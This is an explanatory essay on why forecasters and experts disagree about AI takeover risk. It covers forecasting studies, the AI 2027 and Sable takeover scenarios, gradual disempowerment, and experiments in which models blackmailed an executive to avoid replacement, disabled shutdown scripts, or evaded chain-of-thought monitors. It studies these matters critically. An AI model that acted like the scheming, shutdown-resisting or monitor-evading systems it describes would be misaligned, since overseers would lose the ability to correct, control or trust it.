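After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments for AI risk, while others suspected that the experts had talked only to each other. The institute tested these suspicions in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the study, which recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. All the sceptics had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

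The institute paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate for 2100. The answers would usually be known by 2030. Participants and researchers together came up with about 250 ideas. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of the resulting questions and spent about an hour on each of four more.

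They disagreed about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

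Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4, so events outside the project had influenced those three more than the sceptics had. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap does not show how divided experts are in general.

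The definition also excludes takeovers that leave most people alive and the economy running. One concerned participant lowered an estimate for roughly this reason, moving some of the probability from catastrophe to takeover. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, said he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and that the focus on extinction might be misleading. The study's figures are therefore a poor guide to the probability of a takeover and are not comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, which covers any permanent loss of control.

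Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. In a survey at the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. The sceptics' main point was that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. A concerned participant replied, "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Soares had made the same reply to Carlsmith.

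People in other fields don't often convert each other in such projects either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on a joint study with an intellectual opponent. About 34% said someone had changed a belief, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Questions that might have closed the gap

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

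Rosenberg and colleagues calculate the effect for a pair they call Yael and Blake. Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and Blake at 0.20%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the testers found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would hardly change, narrowing the gap to about 19. After weighting the two outcomes by how likely the pair thought each was, the researchers expected the gap to shrink by about one point, or roughly 5%. Nearly all of that would come from concerned people lowering their estimates if the testers didn't find the abilities.

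Arithmetic explains part of this apparent stubbornness. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't believe there is more than a one-in-ten chance of rising above 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of holding a 1% estimate already contributes the full 0.1% to that average. The sceptics did say they would react to evidence. If METR found these abilities, their median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, a large change of mind even though it closes less than one percentage point of the gap.

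Several popular topics were useless as cruxes because they made no difference to the median person in either group: whether AI speeds up the American economy by 2030, whether it can write successful apps by itself, and whether governments require testing.

Each group cared a great deal about whether its own peers would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers halved theirs by 2030, while the median sceptic's estimate would not change. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters as a group would become more worried. Participants may be conforming to their peers. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people see a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, but they couldn't separate the two explanations.

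### Slow change or a more intelligent species

Despite their different headline numbers, the two groups made some similar long-term forecasts. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields of mental work (the median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

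Much of the disagreement was about speed. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, and the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The groups also differed over how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

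Rosenberg and colleagues trace these differences to broader worldviews. Many sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought a widespread and resourceful species was very unlikely to die out quickly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and they expected a still more intelligent newcomer to be bad for humanity. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

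Takeover stories caused some of the disagreement. Summarising the sceptics' case, one concerned participant wrote that a story of how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a probability. Another listed, as a reason for scepticism, the lack of a very concrete story in which everybody dies. If a forecaster objects both that an estimate rests on a story and that the story is too vague, the other side has no acceptable way to argue. But the sceptics could answer this criticism, because they had named test results that would raise their estimates.

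### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a similar split in a survey of 111 people who worked in or studied machine learning, whose answers tended to fall into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophe seriously.

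The clusters are tendencies, and many people didn't fit neatly into either. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. Instrumental convergence is the technical term for the idea behind instrumental goals, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

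Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That is possible, but people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to learn the terms researchers use, so their scepticism may have come first. The links are also weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also had participants read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and none of them changed opinions enough to rule out chance. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed answered the survey, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

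### Values and beliefs about the facts

Readers who see the takeover story as a metaphor could take all this as confirmation, since estimates that depend on worldviews may measure the forecaster instead of the danger. One of Field's respondents dismissed the assigned reading as "just the usual dramatric narrativization of events".

Field's best evidence for this view is that those who hoped for general AI soon tended to agree that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, while those who wanted nobody ever to build general AI averaged 1.8. Whether an off switch works doesn't depend on anyone's hopes, so wishful thinking may be shaping beliefs about the machine, as the cultural theory of risk would predict. But the beliefs could also be shaping the hopes, since a person who becomes convinced that the switch will fail has a good reason to want a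 delay.

The worldviews in the institute's study are mostly factual beliefs. Historians can study how fast societies change, and biologists can study what happened to other species when humans arrived. One concerned participant treated the fate of other species as a factual question, lowering an estimate during the project after learning more about how often species had died out after humans appeared. Trust in long theoretical arguments is harder to classify because it is partly temperament, but anyone could check how often such arguments have led to correct predictions.

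The two sides did not seem far apart morally either. Some sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD on guests of the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disputes about AI risk into those over definitions, facts, causes and morals. It attributes the dispute over existential risk mainly to different assumptions about causes, especially about whether designers can control a complex system or whether it will behave in ways nobody designed. It finds no significant disagreement about moral values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the result fits what Rosenberg and colleagues found with much more careful methods.

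These studies support the weak claim but not the strong one, because a sceptic's estimate of 0.12% depends on a worldview just as a concerned forecaster's estimate of 20% does.

### How the forecasters have done so far

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, but some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. In 2022, participants predicted when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The experts expected it in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

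Other questions seem to have gone the same way. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an unsigned reference page and so a weak source, says a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had badly underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the AI test results that occurred.

This record weakens part of the sceptics' case. People who expected slow change were wrong about AI over three years, so they should be less sure of a date like 2450. The record is much weaker evidence against their estimates of catastrophe, because they already thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, and those estimates hardly depended on how soon it learned to write software or do mathematics. They could be wrong by ten years about when AI would win a mathematics contest and still be right that people will keep control of it.

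Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions. In one long-running competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. Experts have beaten simple extrapolation on some questions 25 years ahead, but they did much worse than on questions two years ahead, and nobody has tested forecasts 77 years ahead. Very small probabilities are also hard to check. If a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to events that really happen 1% of the time, it would take about 300 such questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the events happen. A forecaster could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten for a whole career without anyone noticing.

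### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on such estimates. They find no sound basis for a figure. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no such theory covers AI and the society around it. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody has shown that forecasters are skilled at judging events like this. They call the result pseudo-quantification, because a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. They accept that waiting for solid evidence might mean acting too late, but respond that governments have to set priorities, and give alien invasion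 as an example of a threat on which governments spend little.

The blogger titotal makes a similar point about data in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers can plot deaths from terrorist attacks and extend the trend to larger attacks. AI has killed too few people for a good trend line, and any line would describe present systems, not the future ones that people fear.

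Hickman (2024) defends the estimates in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that probabilities for rare or unique events can still be useful to policymakers alongside scenarios and other methods. Hickman worked on the forecasting site Metaculus and had helped run the 2023 study. Unlike a vague claim such as "there is a serious risk," written probabilities let others check who has been right about AI's progress. The forecast of 2035, for example, turned out to be wrong.

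Declining to give a number still involves a judgement, because a government that does nothing acts as if the risk were too small to justify acting. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that some proposed restrictions would probably make an existential catastrophe more likely, and it is hard to see how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their stronger advice is that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Lohn (2026) also looks for a middle position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepting that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but saying that analysts can describe uncertainty without giving a probability.

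How precise a risk estimate a government needs depends on the cost of the safety measure it is considering. Suppose, with invented figures, that a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. The measure is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%, so a forecaster who estimates the chance at 0.12% and one who estimates it at 20% would both recommend it. If the measure costs $100 billion, the chance has to be above 10%, and only the second forecaster would recommend it.

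## Detailed takeover scenarios compared with events

Readers who find the takeover argument too vague can now consult several detailed accounts of how people could lose control to AI. In one an AI deceives the company that built it, in another an AI escapes, and in a third people lose control without any revolt.

### An intelligence explosion inside one company

*AI 2027* follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In February 2027 China steals one of its models. By March OpenBrain has a model that writes code better than any engineer, and by September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned. It keeps working instead of trying to escape, but it sabotages the research that might expose it and plans to build a successor that shares its aims. Weaker models detect signs of this, and someone leaks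 a memo to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives then has to decide whether to slow down while a Chinese rival is two months behind OpenBrain.

In the first ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. The American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, arrange a sham peace deal and build a robot economy that can run without people. In 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the second ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with more transparent models, and humans stay in charge, though perhaps only a few of them.

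Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. He and his colleagues wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", but admitted that "much of this is guesswork". They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, and said in *Introducing AI 2027* that he could take no credit for the forecast itself.

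Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster and co-author, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team tried to choose the most likely option for the main points, such as whether the machines would be misaligned and how involved the government would get. The team then filled in details that it knew were unlikely. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular aims that Agent-4 ends up with.

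Always choosing the most likely event would have made the story less realistic. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month, which has about a 67% chance of happening at least once over three years. A good scenario therefore needs some surprises, even though each particular one probably won't happen.

The killing is one of the less certain parts of the story. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources, and many of his co-authors put it close to 50% when they wrote the story. They think humanity has already lost by the end of 2027, more than two years before anyone dies, so the takeover does not depend on the biological weapon.

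Lifland and his co-authors wrote the hopeful ending second, partly to show readers that they weren't certain of disaster. For a while they tried to write one in which people took much longer than two or three months to make the machines safe, but Lifland said they couldn't find a version that seemed politically realistic. So in the published ending, humanity survives partly by luck.

### The forecast under the story

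The dates come from a two-stage forecast. The first stage predicts when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding, using METR's time horizon. This measures the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that a system can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%. METR found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that.

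Lifland's team had to guess how long a horizon full automation would require and how fast the horizon would keep growing. It gave a 45% chance to steady doubling, 45% to progressively faster doubling, and 10% to a slowdown. In the accelerating case, each doubling took about 90% as long as the one before.

A small change to that figure makes a large difference. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, an infinite number of doublings takes 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 40 months. The horizon is then infinite, which for Lifland means that the system can outdo people at tasks of any length. Reaching that point takes 80 months at 95%, and more than 33 years at 99%.

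In the second stage, the team predicted how long AI would take to get from automated coding to superintelligence. For each step, they estimated how many years human researchers would need without AI help, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. If a step would take people three years and AI makes the work five times faster, it takes about seven months. In the story, this all happens between March and December 2027, though the team thought progress that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

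Nothing comparable supports the claim that the machines will be misaligned. Lifland told AXRP that the team worked out Agent-4's aims on a whiteboard and that misalignment was the team's median view from the start. He also said he was "generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well". The takeover depends on the same kind of personal judgement as Carlsmith's figure for difficulty, though the charts beside the text may lead readers to think that the whole plot has a numerical basis.

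### The criticism of the timeline

The most thorough technical criticism came from titotal (2025), a computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal objected above all to the accelerating curve. In the 90% case, the curve reaches infinity after 40 months whether today's systems can manage one-minute tasks or ten-hour ones, so their present ability doesn't affect the date. titotal thinks a model should have strong theoretical support or a good fit with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it.

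Other readers of the code had similar doubts. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier trial of the simulation in which its author set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's work but says that in several places it demands too close a match with past data.

Lifland accepted some of the objections and changed the model. He also found that the model overestimated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. In the original model, if AI doubled researchers' productivity, progress stayed twice as fast. But discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so the same AI help produces less over time. The team also replaced an incorrectly drawn graph on the website.

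Lifland kept the accelerating curve and now gives it a probability of about 90%. He reasons that machines will eventually beat the best people at tasks of every length, and that steady doubling would never get them there. This is a fair argument that the curve must steepen at some point if machines do eventually surpass people at everything, but it doesn't establish whether that happens in 2027 or 2050. Lifland acknowledged that he set the steepness largely by intuition and that someone with different intuitions could get a much later date from the same data.

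The team's newer model, which AI Futures Project announced in December 2025, also makes Good's intelligence explosion depend on two numbers. In the model, making AI software ten times more efficient multiplies research effort by 10 to the power M, and the next tenfold gain needs 10 to the power β times as much accumulated research. If M is larger than β, each tenfold gain comes sooner than the last. With M at 1 and β at 0.7, each takes half as long as the one before. If the two values are swapped, each takes twice as long and there is no explosion. This condition is more useful than Good's "unquestionably" because researchers can try to measure both numbers. Lifland said that hardly anyone had published work on M, which depends on how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments.

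### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own forecasts and estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
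| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other American companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on how AI Futures Project averaged its predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so it averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. AI Futures Project also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research at the time of publication. It explained that METR had not yet released a trial in which open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools.

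AI 2027, published in April 2025, puts superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months later. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 49 months and arrive in the spring or summer of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected spending on chips and researchers to grow more slowly by then, so they moved the date to mid-2030.

A score of 65% is respectable for a forecast this specific. In an earlier scenario, from 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, though he also predicted many things that didn't happen. Both records are evidence that he is good at forecasting AI's progress.

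Neither is much evidence about a takeover. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded numbers for test scores, revenue, company value, computing power and the speed of research. None of these measures whether a machine is deceiving its makers or whether people could stop it. Someone who correctly forecast car sales in 1910 might still have been badly wrong about road deaths. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade the claims about alignment until something goes seriously wrong.

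Readers should also be careful with resemblances to the news. In the story, an insider's warning about Agent-4 becomes public in October 2027, and Coxon's resignation made headlines in September 2026. But people had left AI companies with public warnings before, including Kokotajlo, so such an event was easy to imagine.

The press has also confused forecasts of AI progress with forecasts of takeover. The Irish Examiner's headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* referred to a new forecast that put superintelligence in 2034, but the article itself noted that the forecast gave no date for humanity's destruction.

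Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about the new dates. In the AXRP interview, released in August 2026 but conducted some months earlier, Lifland said Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts at nearly all mental work was 2030, two years later than his median when they published. Lifland's own median was 2035. He said both might soon move earlier because of new models and Anthropic's growing revenue. Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance that such AI would arrive by the end of 2027.

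The team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what the team thinks governments should do, so it shouldn't be graded as a prediction. In it, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement, check each other's compliance, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

### Reading the scenario as hard science fiction

Some readers think *AI 2027* is best read as hard science fiction, which takes a premise literally and works out its consequences. The premise here is that AI can improve itself until it far exceeds people at almost everything, and the characters are countries, companies and machines. The first ending uses two very old plots, in which the proud fall and a trusted adviser betrays the king. It closes with a horror image of machines breeding humanlike creatures to sit at desks and approve of whatever the machines do. In the second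 ending, a safe superintelligence plays the genie in the bottle.

This reading helps a critic find the assumptions that matter. Someone who doubts that AI can improve itself so fast doesn't need to argue about whether China would steal a model in February. It also helps the critic see how much the hopeful ending assumes, since everything good in it follows from the company building a superintelligence that does what its makers want.

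The plot is old, but Lifland gave AXRP practical reasons for Agent-4 to behave like a treacherous adviser, and these can be judged apart from the plot. If Agent-4 escaped, it would have few chips to run on, and people might notice and unite against it. If it stayed, the company would give it computing power and increasingly let it make decisions. Lifland thought escape might make more sense for a machine that couldn't pass on its aims to its successor.

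Language models learn by imitating human writing, including science fiction, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues also remark in the scenario that science fiction "tropes" seem to turn up in the behaviour of real systems. If they are right, a story about machines could affect what machines do, which makes it harder to separate fiction from forecast. A critic who identified such a trope in the takeover story would then have found a possible cause of the danger.

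### A predictable ending by an unpredictable route

Yudkowsky and Soares include a story they present as fiction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which has a long-term memory, does much of its thinking in a form that people can't read, and thinks better when it runs on more chips. Galvanic leaves Sable working on famous mathematical problems, and during that run it finds a way to protect its aims from further training. Copies of Sable later cooperate to get the model out of the company. Sable acquires money and human helpers, then releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. The survivors give Sable more and more computing power to find treatments and replace lost workers, until it no longer needs them.

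Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow this plot. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They say this outcome is predictable even though the events leading to it are not, just as someone who drops an ice cube into hot water knows it will melt but can't say where each molecule will go.

People can be sure about the ice because a well-tested law of physics covers every path the molecules might take. Yudkowsky and Soares need equally general reasons to believe that present methods would almost always produce a superintelligence with aims that leave no room for people, and that such a machine would defeat any attempt to stop it. Being 95% confident of an ending that requires both claims to be true means being about 97% confident of each.

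Reviewers disputed both claims. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that a machine's aims could be imperfect without being lethal, and that developers have more control over training than evolution had over humans. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the case depends on a sudden jump in ability that Yudkowsky and Soares do too little to defend. Alexander, who was more sympathetic, also thought the Sable plot relied too much on a sudden breakthrough.

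The book contains an answer to Collier. However gradual the progress, there must be a first machine that could kill everyone if it tried, and everything people have learned by then will have come from machines that couldn't. Engineers who launch a space probe are in a similar position, because they can test it on the ground but can't repair it after launch. This is a good reason to worry, but space probes often work, so it doesn't justify the certainty in the book's title. Lessons from weaker machines are also more likely to carry over when the next machine is similar, and small steps keep the differences smaller.

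Yudkowsky and Soares allow for any route to takeover, so proving Sable's virus impossible would not refute them, and finding it believable is little reason to agree with them.

### Losing influence without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors describe a takeover with no villain, escape or virus. They start by observing that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence gives ordinary people some power even where laws don't.

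AI could remove that need. Companies that replace their staff with AI undercut those that don't, and companies that let AI make their decisions outpace those whose managers insist on understanding them. As wages shrink, governments get more of their revenue from AI businesses and have less reason to listen to voters. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which influences the laws they support. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. In the end, people may still vote and own shares, but with little effect on what happens.

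This counts as an AI takeover if the loss is permanent and people would have refused the whole outcome had it been offered to them at once. It could happen even if no single system seeks power and every machine does exactly what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues treat capitalism as a cause in their scenario, where competition between companies does most of the damage. Unlike Čapek's robots, which stand for workers, the machines in this scenario replace workers. Chiang's complaint that fears about AI are really fears about capitalism seems to fit the scenario well, but a critic who makes it has described the mechanism and would still have to show that the mechanism won't work.

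The story is about more than capitalism. Two socialist states with rival armies would feel the same pressure to hand over decisions to faster machines. Capitalism has also depended on human labour so far, which is why strikes work. Kulveit and colleagues fear an economy that no longer depends on it, and no such economy exists today.

The best available comparison is with countries that depend on oil revenue. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes are often less answerable to their citizens, though political scientists disagree about how much oil is to blame. Norway has stayed democratic, and it had strong institutions before it found oil, which suggests that countries could protect themselves by acting early.

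The argument is weakest on permanence. If machines do what their owners ask, people could ask them for warnings and for help writing better laws, and voters could tax AI businesses while they still had the power. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that nobody wants to be the first to give up an advantage, as with climate change. But countries have been slow to make climate policy without losing the ability to make it.

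### The rival forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject numerical estimates of existential risk, published a competing account of the future in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to become as important as electricity or the internet, but over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used AI tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in a hospital study.

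They also distinguish intelligence from power. A clever system can do little harm if people limit its access, monitor it and keep the ability to shut it down, as engineers do with other hazardous machinery. They doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

The same six tests apply to all four accounts.

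| | OpenBrain | Sable | Gradual disempowerment | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism for each step | Yes, often month by month | Yes, after an invented breakthrough | Yes, in general terms | Yes, based on past technologies |
| Probabilities | For the speed of progress only | None for the steps | None | None |
| Outcome and date | Loss of control in 2027, deaths in 2030 | Extinction, no date | Permanent loss of influence, no date | Human control for decades |
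| Other routes and stopping points | Two endings and a decision between them | Many routes claimed; people must stop before building it | Many chances to change course | Several dangers, each with safeguards |
| Observations that would change the estimate | Slower progress, or machines that reason in readable English | Few that people could make in time | People keeping their income and political influence | Fast adoption in dangerous work |
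| Outside assessment | Of the timeline, by critics | By book reviewers | By academic reviewers | By critics and rival forecasters |

None of the four gives a probability for the step at which people do or don't lose control. Narayanan and Kapoor base their confidence that people will keep control on past technologies, which are a good guide only if AI resembles them in the ways that matter. Unlike the electric motor, AI may be able to design better versions of itself.

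The evidence from 2025 is mixed. Revenue grew slightly faster than Kokotajlo's team predicted, which is weak evidence against slow adoption, although customers can pay for a tool without giving it control. METR's trial supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because tools that did well on coding tests still slowed down the developers in the trial. The tools were from early 2025, and METR has since had trouble repeating the measurement because developers no longer want to work without AI.

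The first half of the OpenBrain story could happen even if hospitals and factories adopted AI slowly, because the intelligence explosion happens inside one company, on its own computers. Slow adoption would be a serious obstacle to the second half, in which governments and armies hand over decisions to AI within about a year. Kokotajlo's team expects fear of China to overcome these institutions' caution, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to remain slow even when they are afraid.

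The two teams published a joint essay in *Asterisk* in November 2025 that showed they agreed on much. They accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably do what its makers want, and that AI should not control critical systems in the meantime.

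## Tests of AI systems and the incidents of 2026

The extremely capable systems that Kokotajlo's team and its critics argue about don't exist yet, so nobody can run experiments on them. But researchers have tested current systems for the behavior that most takeover stories begin with, such as deceiving an overseer or resisting shutdown. In 2026, AI companies also began to report such behavior in cases that nobody had staged.

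### Blackmail and shutdown in experiments

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. In the best-known experiment, a model managed the email of an invented company, with the goal of promoting American industry. The emails showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive meant to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

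Anthropic then varied the set-up to find the cause. When the models faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals, they almost never blackmailed anyone. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or exploit their private affairs reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it. Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to state whether it thought the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test.

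Hou and colleagues quote a passage in which Anthropic attributed the harmful conduct to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. In the same passage, Anthropic said it knew of no case of such conduct outside experiments.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let people switch them off. They gave 13 models a series of simple problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems, for example by disabling the script. One model resisted in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

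*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Some current systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Some future systems will do so unless developers take substantial steps to prevent it.
3. Some future systems will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe.

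Schlatter's experiment supports the first claim and gives some reason to believe the second. But a model skipping a shutdown script to finish math problems is poor evidence for the third.

Conflicting instructions may also have confused the models, which were told both to finish the problems and to accept being switched off. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated an early version of the experiment in 2025 and found that the models they tested stopped resisting once they were told that shutdown took priority over the task. Schlatter and colleagues later found that some models resisted despite clear instructions, so confusion can't explain every case. But they also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the developer's standing rules than when it was in the user's message, and a settled drive to survive would probably not depend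 on where the instruction appeared.

### The comparison with talking apes

In the 1970s, several research teams tried to teach sign language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace thought at first that his chimpanzee, Nim, was forming sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this episode with research on AI "scheming", the secret and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. All of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI for dangers, so their criticism came from within the field. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that researchers studying scheming could make the same mistakes.

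The scenario in the blackmail experiment resembles a thriller, with an affair, a deadline and a villain, so a model that has learned from thrillers may just be continuing the plot. Calling this "blackmail" also suggests that the model fears being replaced, which the experiment can't detect.

Anthropic's defenders can answer the criticism about anecdotes well, because the company reported rates over many runs and compared them with runs that had no conflict. They can also defend the artificial settings by comparing them to crash tests, which are useful even though most journeys don't end in a crash. A crash test can reveal a fault, but it can't show how often drivers will crash, and Anthropic's 96% likewise doesn't estimate how often office software will blackmail people. As for vocabulary, an email that threatens to expose an affair does the same harm whatever the sender feels. The demand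 for a theory is harder to meet, because researchers disagree about whether a model in such a test is pursuing a goal, playing a part or misunderstanding its instructions, and each explanation predicts different behavior elsewhere.

Testing has since become harder. OpenAI's safety report on its newest models, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before acting.

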